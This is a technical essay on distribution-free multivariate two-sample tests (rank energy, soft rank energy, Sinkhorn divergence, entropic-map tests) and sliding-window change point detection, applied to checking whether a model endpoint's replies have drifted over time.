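In $d$ dimensions, Deb and Sen replace the numbers $1/N,\dots,N/N$ with fixed reference points $h_1,\dots,h_N$ that fill the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ evenly. They recommend the Halton sequence, a standard way to generate such points. They pool the two samples, so that $N=m+n$, and match each observation to a different reference point so that the total squared distance is as small as possible. An observation's multivariate rank is the reference point it is matched to. Observations in the middle of the data are matched to points near the centre of the cube, and outlying ones to points near its faces and corners. Deb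 and Sen credit Marc Hallin and co-authors with this way of defining ranks.

Rank energy is the energy distance between the ranks of the two samples. Writing $R(X_i)$ for the rank of $X_i$,

$$\mathrm{RE}=\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\lVert R(X_i)-R(Y_j)\rVert-\frac1{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert R(X_i)-R(X_j)\rVert-\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\lVert R(Y_i)-R(Y_j)\rVert .$$

In one dimension this is twice the Cramér–von Mises statistic, a classical measure of the gap between two cumulative distribution functions.

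The null distribution is exact for the same reason as on a line. The best matching depends on the positions of the pooled points but not on their sample labels. If the data are continuous, this matching is unique with probability one. If nothing has changed, then for a fixed set of pooled points, every way of assigning the labels "March" and "June" is equally likely. Since each point is matched to its own reference point, June's ranks are equally likely to be any $n$ of the $N$ reference points. The reference points do not depend on the data, so neither do the possible values of rank energy or their probabilities.

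With two replies a month, each described by two numbers, we can list every possible outcome. The first four Halton points in the square are (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3), (3/4, 1/9) and (1/8, 4/9). They can be split into two pairs in three ways, which give rank energies of 0.84, 0.30 and 0.29. Under the null hypothesis, each value has probability 1/3 for any continuous data.

For larger samples, a tester can repeatedly split the reference points into two groups at random and record how often each value of $\mathrm{RE}$ occurs. Deb and Sen also show that, as both samples grow, $\frac{mn}{m+n}\mathrm{RE}$ tends to a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, $\sum_j\tau_jZ_j^2$. The weights $\tau_j$ depend only on the dimension, and they tabulate the resulting thresholds for up to eight dimensions.

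The ordinary energy distance is not distribution-free. Averaged over all relabellings, $\frac{mn}{m+n}$ times the energy distance equals the mean distance between two different pooled points. For raw data this mean depends on the units and the spread, whereas for ranks it depends only on the reference points and is about 0.66 in three dimensions.

The exact null distribution holds in any dimension and at any sample size. Deb and Sen also prove that the population version of rank energy is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and that the test's power tends to one against any fixed difference between distributions with densities. Unlike the ordinary energy distance, rank energy doesn't require the data to have a finite mean. Deb and Sen know of only one other multivariate two-sample test with the same guarantees, Rosenbaum's, which pairs off the pooled observations.

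### Ties

The distribution-free property depends on the best matching being unique. If two replies are identical, swapping their reference points gives an equally good matching, but the swap changes the statistic if one reply is from March and the other from June. Deb and Sen note that even one-dimensional ranks lose their known distribution when the data are not continuous.

The harm from ties depends on how the software chooses among equally good matchings. Suppose an endpoint gives the same one-word answer four times in March and four times in June. Every matching is equally good, and a solver that keeps to the order of the list will give March ranks 1 to 4 and June ranks 5 to 8. Rank energy is then 0.6875, with a p-value of 0.029, so the test would raise a false alarm every time even though all the replies are identical.

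Ties are common in text because a yes-or-no question has few distinct answers, a low temperature makes a model repeat itself, and identical strings have identical embeddings. Word counts can tie even when the replies differ.

One remedy is to put the pooled replies in random order before running the solver. The order then carries no information about the labels, so the null distribution is exact again. Adding a little independent noise to every observation also works. Masud, Lyu and Aeron (2021), in *Soft and subspace robust multivariate rank tests*, add such noise after projecting data onto fewer dimensions, since projected data also violate the continuity assumption. With either remedy, two people who analyse the same data can get different p-values. Giving tied replies the average of their reference points avoids the arbitrary choice, but the set of ranks then depends on the pattern of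 ties, so the universal threshold no longer applies.

Embeddings of length one all lie on a sphere, which has no volume, so they cannot have the kind of density that Deb and Sen assume. The null distribution is still exact if the best matching is unique with probability one, but the proof that the test eventually detects every change does not cover this case.

### Soft ranks

Like any unregularised transport plan, the best matching is slow to find and can change abruptly. To obtain ranks that vary smoothly, Masud and colleagues used an entropy-regularised plan $\pi$ between the pooled sample and the reference points. Each observation now sends some mass to every reference point, and its soft rank is the average position of that mass:

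$$R_\varepsilon(X_i)=\frac{\sum_j\pi_{ij}h_j}{\sum_j\pi_{ij}} .$$

Soft rank energy (sRE) is the energy distance between the soft ranks of the two samples. Identical replies get identical soft ranks, so ties no longer have to be broken arbitrarily.

The smallest possible example shows what the averaging costs. Take one reply from March and one from June, each described by a single number, with reference points 1/2 and 1. The ordinary ranks always differ by 1/2, so rank energy is always 1. If the two observations are a distance $s$ apart, and the cost is squared distance, the soft ranks differ by

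$$\tfrac12\tanh\!\left(\frac{s}{4\varepsilon}\right).$$

At $\varepsilon=0.1$, soft rank energy is therefore 0.99 when the observations are 1 apart and 0.24 when they are 0.1 apart. A change of units from metres to decimetres would change the result, whereas rank energy would stay the same. Multiplying the data by 10 has the same effect as dividing $\varepsilon$ by 10. (For the Sinkhorn divergence the factor was 100, but there both sides of the transport problem scale, and here the reference points stay put.)

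The same thing happens to the whole set of ranks in larger samples. Ordinary ranks always fill the same $N$ reference points, but the positions of soft ranks depend on the data. Each soft rank is an average of reference points, so the mean distance between soft ranks can never exceed the mean distance between reference points. By the calculation above, the average null value of soft rank energy is therefore no higher than that of rank energy. A threshold taken from rank energy will usually be too high, which makes missed changes more likely than false alarms. Collecting more data at the same $\varepsilon$ does not remove the problem, because the soft ranks converge to an arrangement that still depends on the distribution.

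Simulations suggest how small $\varepsilon$ has to be. For each of eight three-dimensional distributions, including Cauchy, Gaussian, log-normal and Laplace ones, Masud and colleagues drew two samples of 200 points 1,000 times. The null curves looked alike across distributions at $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $0.01$, as they did for rank energy itself, but visibly differed in shape at $0.1$ and $1$. Werenski, Masud and colleagues found the same pattern in *On Rank Energy Statistics via Optimal Transport* (2023) on Cauchy, Laplace and two kinds of Gaussian data, again with 200 points per sample and 1,000 draws.

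Both papers compare smoothed curves by eye. This is weak evidence about thresholds, because a 5% threshold depends on the upper tail, where 1,000 draws leave only about 50 values. Two curves could easily look the same even if their false alarm rates were 4% and 6%. The simulated data were also continuous and low-dimensional, unlike most representations of text.

In practice, users may not want such a small $\varepsilon$. *Robust and Efficient Change Point Detection Using Novel Multivariate Rank-Energy GoF Test* (Masud and Aeron, 2021) presents the prospect of a universal threshold as an advantage of rank energy, and argues that soft rank energy nearly keeps this property when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Yet for its three real data sets, two of human movement and one of dancing bees, the paper uses values of $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 2 and thresholds between 0.25 and 0.52. The data have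 different units and the windows different lengths, so these values are not directly comparable with those in the simulations. Still, they look tuned to each problem, which a universal threshold would have made unnecessary.

### The gap from rank energy

Werenski and colleagues bound the difference between the two statistics. They assume that the data lie in a bounded region and that the rank map is $L$-Lipschitz, which means that it stretches the distance between two points by at most a factor of $L$. Then

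$$|\mathrm{sRE}_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\mathrm{RE}(P,Q)|\le CL\sqrt{d\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)+O(\varepsilon)}$$

for some constant $C$. Ignoring the last term, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the bound about sevenfold.

Werenski and colleagues expect from this that soft rank energy will be nearly distribution-free, but the theorem concerns population values, both of which are exactly zero when $P=Q$. It therefore gives no information about how the sample statistics vary around zero, which determines the threshold.

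Masud and Aeron give a simpler and more relevant result. For a fixed set of observations, the regularised plan converges to the best matching as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, so the soft rank energy of that sample converges to its rank energy. If this happens for every sample of a given size, the null distributions converge too. But the result gives no rate of convergence, so a tester cannot use it to decide whether $\varepsilon=0.01$ is small enough for 400 pooled points, let alone 4,000.

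Making $\varepsilon$ very small also loses much of the benefit of regularisation. Masud and Aeron quote a bound on computing time that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Werenski and colleagues prove that the sample value of soft rank energy approaches its population value at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, but the constant contains a factor $e^{22r^2/\varepsilon}$ for data in a ball of radius $r$. With $r=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this factor is about $10^{955}$. The true error is surely far smaller, but the bound is too loose to be useful at the values of $\varepsilon$ where the null curves agree.

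### Does averaging hide some changes?

Although soft ranks are averages, two different distributions cannot have the same soft ranks. Soft rank energy is therefore zero only when the distributions are equal. Masud, Werenski and colleagues (2021), in *Multivariate rank via entropic optimal transport*, prove the converse, that equal distributions give zero energy. They do not prove the "only when" direction, but most of the argument for it follows from their formula for the soft rank.

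In the population version, the reference distribution is uniform over the whole cube. Using half the squared distance as the cost, the soft rank of a point $x$ is the mean of a random point $h$ in the cube, whose density is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{g(h)-\tfrac12\lVert x-h\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $g$ is the column multiplier from the transport problem. Differentiating this mean with respect to $x$ gives the Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives:

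$$J(x)=\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(h\mid x).$$

The density is positive everywhere in the cube, so $h$ varies in every direction, and the covariance matrix is positive definite. This makes the soft rank map the gradient of a strictly convex function. For two different points $x$ and $x'$, integrating the Jacobian along the line between them gives

$$(x-x')\cdot\bigl(R_\varepsilon(x)-R_\varepsilon(x')\bigr)=\int_0^1(x-x')^\top J\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)(x-x')\,dt>0 .$$

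Two different points therefore never have the same soft rank, so $P$ and $Q$ can have the same distribution of soft ranks only if $P=Q$. Soft ranks are bounded, so the energy distance between the two distributions of soft ranks is positive whenever they differ. This holds for every positive $\varepsilon$, including values far too large for the statistic to be distribution-free.

The factor $1/\varepsilon$ in the Jacobian affects sensitivity, though. When $\varepsilon$ is large, all the soft ranks cluster near the centre of the cube, and a real difference may be too small to detect in a sample of realistic size.

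High-dimensional embeddings also limit these tests. With 200 replies on each side, the 400 reference points span at most 399 directions. If the embedding has 1,000 coordinates, neither ordinary nor soft ranks are affected by a difference that lies entirely in the remaining directions. The proof avoids this limit because it uses the whole cube as the reference.

### The null distribution of the Sinkhorn divergence

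The Sinkhorn divergence works with the positions of the data directly, so its null distribution inherits their scale and shape. This is easiest to see with squared cost and very large $\varepsilon$, when the divergence reduces to the squared difference between the sample means. Take $n$ observations a side from a distribution whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$, the variances along its principal directions. If nothing has changed, then as $n$ grows

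$$\frac n2\,\lVert\bar X-\bar Y\rVert^2\ \to\ \sum_{k=1}^d\lambda_kZ_k^2,$$

where the $Z_k$ are independent standard normal variables.

After the test statistic is divided by its average null value, its null distribution still depends on the eigenvalues. The 5% threshold is 3.8 times the average if one eigenvalue is much larger than the rest, but only 1.8 times the average if there are ten equal eigenvalues. A threshold set on one model's responses could therefore be badly wrong for another's, even after rescaling.

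At moderate $\varepsilon$ the limit is again a weighted sum of squared normals, with weights that depend on $P$, the cost and $\varepsilon$. The divergence is zero when $P=Q$ and cannot be negative, so small sampling errors have no first-order effect on it, and their leading effect is quadratic.

The unregularised limit depends on the data as well. For one-dimensional data with distance as the cost, del Barrio and colleagues give the limit for the transport cost between a sample and the distribution it came from. Multiplied by $\sqrt n$, the cost tends to

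$$\int|B(F(x))|\,dx,$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function and $B$ is a Brownian bridge, a random path that starts and ends at zero. Stretching the data tenfold makes this integral ten times as large. If the data were uniform between 0 and 1, $F(x)$ would simply be $x$ and the limit would be known, which is why converting data to ranks helps.

Werenski and colleagues list the Sinkhorn divergence, MMD and Wasserstein distances (which come from the unregularised transport cost) as statistics that are not distribution-free. Rank energy, the energy distance between multivariate ranks, is distribution-free because of the ranks. Deb and Sen propose converting the data to multivariate ranks and then applying any statistic. The Sinkhorn divergence between ordinary multivariate ranks would therefore be distribution-free too.

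### What a universal threshold saves

A permutation test controls the false alarm rate for every one of these statistics if the data are exchangeable. It doesn't assume continuity, so it also handles ties. Deb and Sen rightly present exact distribution-freeness as a way to avoid resampling. The null distribution of rank energy is itself a permutation distribution, since it comes from all possible relabellings, but it is the same for every data set, so a tester can compute it once and reuse it.

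The time saved depends on how much of the calculation has to be repeated after each shuffle.

| Statistic | Universal threshold? | Work for each shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy distance, MMD | no | new sums over a stored table |
| Sinkhorn divergence | no | new Sinkhorn runs |
| Rank energy | yes, without ties | none needed |
| Soft rank energy | approximately, at small ε | new sums over a stored table |

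For a pooled sample of $N$ points, testing the energy distance with a thousand shuffles takes on the order of $1{,}000\,N^2$ operations. Rank energy has a ready-made threshold, so it needs no shuffles, but its matching takes on the order of $N^3$ operations. Ignoring constants, rank energy is therefore slower when the pooled sample has more than 1,000 points.

Soft rank energy is only approximately distribution-free, but this matters much less than it otherwise would because a permutation test is quick to run. The regularised plan, like the matching, depends only on the pooled points and not on their labels. A tester can therefore run Sinkhorn once, store the distances between the soft ranks, and shuffle the labels as quickly as for the ordinary energy distance. The resulting threshold is valid at any $\varepsilon$, so there is little reason to choose a tiny $\varepsilon$ just to make a distribution-free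 threshold roughly right. With the Sinkhorn divergence, the tester has to solve the transport problem again after each shuffle, because a new division of the data changes it.

A universal threshold is most useful when a monitor runs many tests, each at a strict significance level. If it tests 1,000 prompts separately and uses the Bonferroni correction to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, each test needs a p-value of at most 0.00005. With $B$ random shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so every prompt needs at least 19,999 shuffles, or about 20 million for each round of monitoring. With rank energy, one large simulation would provide the threshold for every prompt and every later round, as long as the sample sizes, the dimension and the reference points stay the same. Both methods still need enough replies. With equal sample sizes, swapping the two labels leaves the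 statistic unchanged, so the smallest exact p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to split the data. This first falls below 0.00005 at nine replies per sample.

The monitor could also compute rank energy separately for each prompt and add up the results. If the prompts are independent and there are no ties, the sum is again distribution-free, and the whole set needs only one simulated threshold.

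Change point detectors also make many comparisons. *Change Point Detection with Optimal Transport and Geometric Discrepancy* (Pronko, 2018), for example, ranks a whole series against reference points before scanning it for a change. In such scans, as in single tests, universal thresholds and permutation both assume exchangeability, so neither corrects for dependence between replies.

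## How small a shift can they detect?

A monitor needs power as well as the right false alarm rate, because a test that ignores the data and rejects at random 5% of the time has the right rate but is useless. The power of these tests depends on the kind of change, the number of replies and the choice of $\varepsilon$.

Werenski and colleagues measure the size of a change with the Wasserstein-1 distance, $W_1$, which is the unregularised transport cost with plain distance as the cost. It combines how many replies move with how far they move. For example, $W_1$ is 3 if every reply grows by 3 words or if 1% of replies grow by 300 words.

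### Two theorems about small changes

Rank energy can be close to its maximum even when $W_1$ is tiny. To prove this, Werenski and colleagues take two distributions whose rank energy is near its maximum and shrink both by the same factor. The best matching depends only on relative positions, so every rank stays the same while $W_1$ shrinks by that factor. For example, when June has the four longest replies, $W_1$ is 4 and rank energy is 0.6875. Dividing all eight word counts by 1,000 lowers $W_1$ to 0.004 and leaves rank energy at 0.6875.

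This could matter for an endpoint that gives nearly the same answer every time. Suppose a tester embeds the March replies on one kind of chip and the June replies on another, and rounding shifts all the June vectors slightly in one direction. If the vectors within each month vary by less than this shift, rank energy will be near its maximum.

Werenski and colleagues saw something similar in accelerometer recordings of human activity. Rank energy peaked while people were at rest and the readings barely varied. They count these peaks as false alarms because the activity had not changed, although the distribution of the readings may well have shifted slightly. If two samples do come from the same distribution, the exact null distribution still limits the false alarm rate to 5%.

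The theorem's two distributions are close together because both are concentrated near a single point, so the theorem does not show that a slight change to a widely spread distribution makes rank energy jump.

Soft rank energy behaves differently. With half the squared distance as the cost, Werenski and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{sRE}_\varepsilon(P,Q)\le\frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\,W_1(P,Q).$$

(They use the name for the square root of this quantity, so in their notation the left-hand side is squared.) The proof pairs each point of $P$ with the point of $Q$ that the optimal plan sends it to. By the triangle inequality, the energy distance between the soft ranks is at most twice the average distance between the soft ranks of paired points. The soft rank map has Jacobian $\mathrm{Cov}(h\mid x)/\varepsilon$, and the variance of a random point in the unit cube is at most $d$ in any direction.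 The map therefore stretches distances by at most a factor of $d/\varepsilon$, which gives the bound.

Werenski and colleagues conclude that $\varepsilon$ acts as a sensitivity setting. With a small $\varepsilon$ the statistic responds to slight changes, and with a large one it stays low unless the distributions are far apart. This description is fair for a detector with a fixed threshold but misleading for a permutation test, because there the threshold falls along with the statistic.

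The limit of large $\varepsilon$ shows why. The conditional distribution of $h$ is then almost uniform over the cube, with variance 1/12 in each coordinate, so the Jacobian is close to the identity matrix divided by $12\varepsilon$. The soft ranks are simply a shrunken copy of the data, and

$$\mathrm{sRE}_\varepsilon(P,Q)\approx\frac{1}{12\varepsilon}\,\mathcal{E}(P,Q).$$

When $\varepsilon$ is large, the test statistic shrinks by the same factor on shuffled samples as on the original ones, so a permutation test gives nearly the same p-values as one based on the ordinary energy distance. Increasing $\varepsilon$ therefore moves the test from rank energy towards energy distance. This changes which kinds of change the test detects best, but does not make it uniformly less sensitive.

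### The bounds in 384 dimensions

Some widely used embedding models turn a piece of text into 384 numbers. With $d=384$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor $2d/\varepsilon$ is 7,680. Two points in the unit cube are at most $\sqrt d$ apart, so soft rank energy can never exceed $2\sqrt d$, which is about 39. The theorem adds information only if its bound is lower than that, which requires

$$W_1<\frac{39.2}{7{,}680}\approx0.005.$$

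Embeddings of length one can be up to 2 apart. A $W_1$ of 0.005 could mean that every reply moved by 0.005 or that 1% of replies moved by 0.5. For anything larger, the theorem does not rule out even the highest possible value.

Even this is generous, because soft rank energy does not come near 39 in practice. If the March and June replies form two tight clusters far apart, each cluster takes half of the cube and the soft ranks are about half a unit apart, so soft rank energy is about 1. Compared with that value, the bound is informative only when $W_1$ is below roughly 0.0001.

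Part of the problem is that the cube's diagonal grows with the dimension. Werenski and colleagues point out that using a ball of radius one as the reference replaces the factor $2d$ with 8 in any dimension. The statistic then cannot exceed 4, and at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the bound is informative up to $W_1=0.05$.

The bound on the sampling error of soft rank energy, with its factor $e^{22r^2/\varepsilon}$, also gets worse as the dimension grows. For $n$ points a side, the full bound is

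$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\widehat{\mathrm{sRE}}_\varepsilon-\mathrm{sRE}_\varepsilon\bigr|\le\frac{24r\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}{\sqrt{2n}}\,e^{22r^2/\varepsilon}+8\sqrt{\frac{\pi d}{n}}.$$

The proof requires a ball of radius $r$ that contains both the data and the reference cube. Even a ball centred on the cube must have $r^2\ge d/4$, so rescaling the data cannot make $r$ small. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponential factor is at least $e^{165}$, or about $5\times10^{71}$, in three dimensions and at least $10^{9172}$ in 384. Getting the factor below 10 in 384 dimensions would require an $\varepsilon$ of more than 900, where the statistic is just a rescaled energy distance. The second term is also too large to be useful. With 200 replies in each sample, it is about 20 in 384 dimensions, while the statistic is around 1 when the samples are completely separate.

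The bound is so loose because the proof replaces the density of the transport plan at every pair of points with its worst case, $e^{4r^2/\varepsilon}$, and compounds such worst cases over several steps. Early bounds for the transport cost contained a similar factor. *Stability and Sample Complexity of Divergence Regularized Optimal Transport* (2022) traces it to an exponential term in the dual problem, which is the equivalent problem of finding the multipliers. Later bounds avoid that factor, but those bounds, such as the one from González-Sanz and colleagues, apply to the transport cost and not to the soft ranks. For soft rank energy at practical settings, theory therefore gives a rate of convergence but no usable sample size.

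### Samples overstate the distance

It is hard to measure $W_1$ directly and ignore anything below a chosen tolerance, because two samples from the same distribution differ by chance. Two samples of 50 points, both uniform between 0 and 1, have an average $W_1$ of about 0.06. With 500 points in each sample, the average is still about 0.02, and in high dimensions it shrinks far more slowly as the samples grow.

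Hung (2026), in *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias*, warns political scientists about this problem. They use $W_1$ to compare the opinions of voters and politicians, and often attach a bootstrap interval, computed by resampling each group with replacement. The interval does not correct the bias. The two samples already differ by chance, so the resampled distances cluster around or above the inflated value. Because distances cannot be negative, the interval will almost always exclude zero, even when the populations are identical. The standard bootstrap correction, which doubles the observed distance and subtracts the average resampled one, can give a negative distance.

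Another way to measure ordinary variation is to split the baseline sample in half and compute the distance between the halves. Hung objected that the halves are smaller than the samples in the real comparison. In one dimension, two halves of 250 replies differ by about 1.4 times as much, on average, as two full samples of 500. A threshold based on the halves would therefore be too high, and the monitor would miss changes.

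Hung recommends shuffling the labels while keeping the original sample sizes. In simulations with identical populations, the resulting test rejected between 4.4% and 5.1% of the time. Hung also suggests reporting how far the observed distance exceeds the average shuffled distance. This excess is easier to interpret than the raw distance, but it is not an unbiased estimate of the true $W_1$.

The self-costs in the Sinkhorn divergence correct a different bias, as Hung notes, one that comes from $\varepsilon$ and not from sampling.

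### The entropic-map test

Simulations are a better guide to power than the bounds. The most useful ones here come from Ma and colleagues, who compared their new test with six existing tests.

Soft ranks send each observation to an average of reference points. The new test works in the other direction and sends each reference point to an average of observations. The reference distribution $U$ is uniform on the ball of radius one. For a sample $X_1,\dots,X_n$, the algorithm finds the entropy-regularised plan between $U$ and the sample, then computes for each reference point $u$

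$$T_P(u)=\frac{\sum_i X_i\,e^{(\psi_i-\frac12\lVert u-X_i\rVert^2)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_i e^{(\psi_i-\frac12\lVert u-X_i\rVert^2)/\varepsilon}},$$

where $\psi_i$ is the multiplier of observation $i$. The second sample gives a map $T_Q$ from the same reference points, and the test statistic is

$$\frac{nm}{n+m}\int\lVert T_P(u)-T_Q(u)\rVert^2\,dU(u).$$

For bounded data and any fixed $\varepsilon$, Ma and colleagues prove that the two population maps agree only if $P=Q$.

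The null distribution depends on the data, so the threshold comes from a weighted bootstrap. In each round, the algorithm gives every observation a random weight with mean one and recomputes both maps. It subtracts the original map from each reweighted map, which removes any real difference between the samples and leaves only random variation, then computes the statistic from the results. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the statistic over 300 rounds. Unlike a permutation threshold, it is only approximately valid, in large samples.

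Each test compared 200 points from a standard normal distribution with 200 points from an altered version of it. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which each test detected the change in five dimensions, at a 5% false alarm rate. The existing tests all used permutation thresholds.

| Change | Energy distance | MMD | Sinkhorn divergence | Wasserstein | Rank energy | Entropic map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
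| Standard deviations 20% larger | 0.632 | 0.797 | 0.645 | 0.579 | 0.096 | 0.414 |
| Correlation of 0.2 between all coordinates | 0.134 | 0.186 | 0.722 | 0.700 | 0.072 | 0.561 |
| Split into two clusters, same mean | 0.301 | 0.440 | 0.739 | 0.708 | 0.065 | 0.588 |
| Wave-like distortion of two coordinates | 0.180 | 0.232 | 0.878 | 0.855 | 0.130 | 0.618 |

No single test was best at detecting every shift. MMD was best at detecting the larger spread but detected the new correlation in fewer than one in five runs, whereas the Sinkhorn divergence detected it in nearly three in four. The Wasserstein test did almost as well as the Sinkhorn divergence throughout, so regularisation added little power here. With 1,000 runs, each figure is uncertain by about ±3 percentage points.

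Rank energy had low power on all four changes. In three cases its power was below 0.10, when rejecting at random would give 0.05. On the correlation change, it reached 0.748 only when the correlation was 0.6, about what the Sinkhorn divergence achieved at 0.2. Ma and colleagues suggest that the ranks lose geometric information. The ordinary energy distance, which uses no ranks, also had a power of only 0.134 on the correlation change, so part of the weakness there seems to come from the energy distance itself.

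The comparison leaves out soft rank energy. With a permutation threshold, its two limits are rank energy and energy distance, which both did poorly on the last three changes. An intermediate $\varepsilon$ might do better than both, but these results give no reason to expect that. For the change in spread, the gap between 0.096 and 0.632 suggests that a fairly large $\varepsilon$ would work best.

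The entropic-map test did best on shifts in the mean. In a separate run with 200 points in each sample, it detected a shift of 0.4 standard deviations along one of five coordinates 87% of the time. It was also faster than the Sinkhorn divergence, taking 1.1 seconds per test in five dimensions compared with 9.8. However, all these data were simulated, and text embeddings have far more than five dimensions.

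### Choosing ε

The simulations also show that setting $\varepsilon$ too low can cause false alarms. Ma and colleagues usually set it to 0.2 times the median squared distance between pooled points. When they lowered the multiple to 0.01 in five dimensions, the entropic-map test raised false alarms in 19% of runs with 200 points in each sample, 80% with 500 and 99% with 1,000. They attribute this to numerical instability. Because the rate rose with sample size, collecting more replies would not have fixed the problem. A permutation threshold would have kept the rate at 5%, even with a badly computed statistic.

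At the other extreme, the test loses power. They set the multiple to 10,000 and split a five-dimensional normal distribution into two clusters with the same overall mean. With 1,000 points a side, power fell to 0.036, compared with 1.000 at a multiple of 0.5. The formula for the map explains the drop. When $\varepsilon$ is large, every reference point goes to an average over nearly the whole sample, so that

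$$T_P(u)\approx\mathbb{E}X+\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(X)\,u,$$

and only the mean survives in the limit. Soft ranks avoid this fate because they average over reference points, which leaves each observation with a position of its own.

A tester who does not know what kind of change to expect can try several values of $\varepsilon$. In *Sinkhorn Treatment Effects*, Agarwal and Luedtke (2026) use the Sinkhorn divergence to compare outcomes with and without a treatment. They compute the statistic for each $\varepsilon$ on a grid, divide it by an upper quantile of its null distribution, and take the largest result. The threshold comes from the null distribution of that maximum, so trying several values does not inflate the false alarm rate. The same idea works with shuffling if the tester recomputes the maximum for every shuffle.

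### Seeing how the distributions differ

The difference $T_P(u)-T_Q(u)$ gives an arrow at each reference point $u$, and these arrows help show what has changed, which a p-value cannot do. Ma and colleagues plotted them for four known changes in two dimensions, with 2,000 points in each sample. A shift in the mean gave nearly parallel arrows of equal length. An increase in spread gave arrows along the radii of the disc, and a new correlation gave a shearing pattern. A wave-like distortion gave arrows that varied from place to place.

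The statistic can also be split into a sum of contributions from the coordinates. For a shift along the first coordinate, that coordinate contributed 99% of the total. The split doesn't always show what kind of change occurred, though. The coordinates contributed roughly equally both when the spread changed and when the correlation changed, and these two cases could be distinguished only by the arrows.

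The paper uses real data to compare where 5,000 members and 5,000 casual users of a Jersey City bicycle-sharing scheme began their rides. All the tests rejected equality of the two distributions. Latitude contributed 57% of the entropic-map statistic and longitude 43%, so the groups differed in both coordinates.

Text embeddings would be harder to interpret because a single coordinate, unlike latitude, usually has no meaning. Rotating the data changes the coordinates' contributions but not the total statistic, so a large contribution from coordinate 212 would reveal little. A tester would learn more by finding the reference points with the longest arrows and reading the replies that carry the most weight there.

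### When only a few replies change

The simulated changes affected the whole distribution. An update to a model may instead alter one reply in a hundred. Let $\eta$ be the fraction of replies that change, and let $R$ be the distribution of the new replies. Then

$$Q=(1-\eta)P+\eta R,\qquad P-Q=\eta(P-R).$$

Energy distance is quadratic in the difference between the distributions, so

$$\mathcal{E}(P,Q)=\eta^2\,\mathcal{E}(P,R).$$

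With $n$ replies from each version of the model, the sample energy distance is multiplied by $n/2$. If nothing has changed, the average result is the mean distance between replies, whatever the value of $n$. A change affecting a fraction $\eta$ of replies adds about $\tfrac n2\eta^2\mathcal{E}(P,R)$ to that average. Detection therefore depends on $n\eta^2$, so a change that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many replies.

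As a rough example, suppose that two old replies are typically 0.5 apart, as are two new ones, and that an old reply and a new one are 1 apart. Then $\mathcal{E}(P,R)=2-0.5-0.5=1$. The null average is 0.5, and the 5% threshold is about 1.9 if the replies vary mainly in one direction or 0.9 if they vary equally in ten. To reach the threshold half the time, the change must add between 0.4 and 1.4. That takes between 80 and 280 replies from each model when 10% of replies change, and between 8,000 and 28,000 when 1% change.

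The same calculation applies to MMD, which is also quadratic, and to both kinds of rank energy, because old and new replies go through the same rank map. Rank energy is therefore at most $2\sqrt d\,\eta^2$ for such a change, or 0.004 in 384 dimensions at $\eta=0.01$. A rare change cannot push rank energy to its maximum, although tightly concentrated distributions can.

Agarwal and Luedtke show that the first derivative of the Sinkhorn divergence vanishes when the two distributions are equal, so a small change enters only through the second-order term, which is proportional to $\eta^2$. They also show that, when nothing has changed, their estimate of the divergence varies on the scale of $1/n$. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore again scales as $n\eta^2$. Ma and colleagues reach the same scaling for the entropic map, proving that a test based on it keeps some power against changes that shrink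 as $1/\sqrt n$.

Better constants are possible, and sometimes they matter more than the rate. Suppose a tester records only whether each reply is a refusal. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% with 80% power takes about 25,000 replies per sample, because ordinary variation in the number of refusals hides the extra ones. If the model never refused before and now refuses 1% of the time, about 800 replies per sample are enough. Six refusals, all in the June sample, give a p-value of 0.03. When a behaviour is new and the tester counts it directly, the required sample size grows as $1/\eta$ instead of $1/\eta^2$.

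Choosing the prompts can help even more. Suppose 1% of all replies have changed, and all of them concern one topic that makes up 2% of the prompts. Half of the replies on that topic have then changed. Testing the topic separately raises $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.5, which cuts the required number of replies by a factor of 2,500, so a few dozen would be ample. A monitor that tests 50 topics separately needs a stricter threshold for each, but this increases the required number of replies far less than mixing the topics together does.

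Hung's simulations show the same dilution when a change affects only one feature of the data. Each group had 1,000 observations, and each observation was a profile of six attributes with three levels each, giving 729 possible profiles. When all six attributes shifted towards higher levels in the second group, with the top level appearing 40% of the time instead of 33%, the permutation test based on $W_1$ detected the change in every run. When only one attribute shifted by the same amount, the test detected it in 35% of runs. A chi-squared test on that attribute alone would detect it about 90% of the time.

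## How does a two-sample statistic become a change point detector?

A two-sample test compares groups that someone has already separated. If nobody knows when the change happened, a detector has to try many dates, and the usual way is to slide a pair of adjacent windows along the series. In the version that Werenski and colleagues use, the algorithm computes, at each time $t$,

$$z_t=D\bigl(\{X_{t-n+1},\dots,X_t\},\ \{X_{t+1},\dots,X_{t+n}\}\bigr),$$

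where $D$ is any two-sample statistic and $n$ is the window length. It then reports the times at which $z_t$ peaks above a threshold. A single change often produces several small peaks close together, so the algorithm also requires a minimum gap between the changes that it reports.

The shape of the peak follows from the mixture formula for rare changes. Suppose the distribution changes once, at $\tau$. When the windows meet $k$ observations before or after $\tau$, one window lies entirely on one side of the change, and a share $k/n$ of the other window comes from that same side. The energy distance is then $(1-k/n)^2$ times its value at $\tau$, so it rises from zero over the $n$ observations before $\tau$ and falls back to zero over the next $n$. The unregularised cost with plain distance is proportional to $1-k/n$, so its peak is triangular.

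### Window length and delay

The algorithm cannot compute $z_t$ until $n$ observations after $t$ have arrived, so it computes the peak value $n$ observations after the change, though $z_t$ may cross the threshold sooner. If the threshold is a quarter of the peak's height, the energy distance reaches it when half of the later window comes from after the change. For a monitor that collects ten replies an hour and uses windows of 200, this happens ten hours after the change, and the peak comes after twenty hours.

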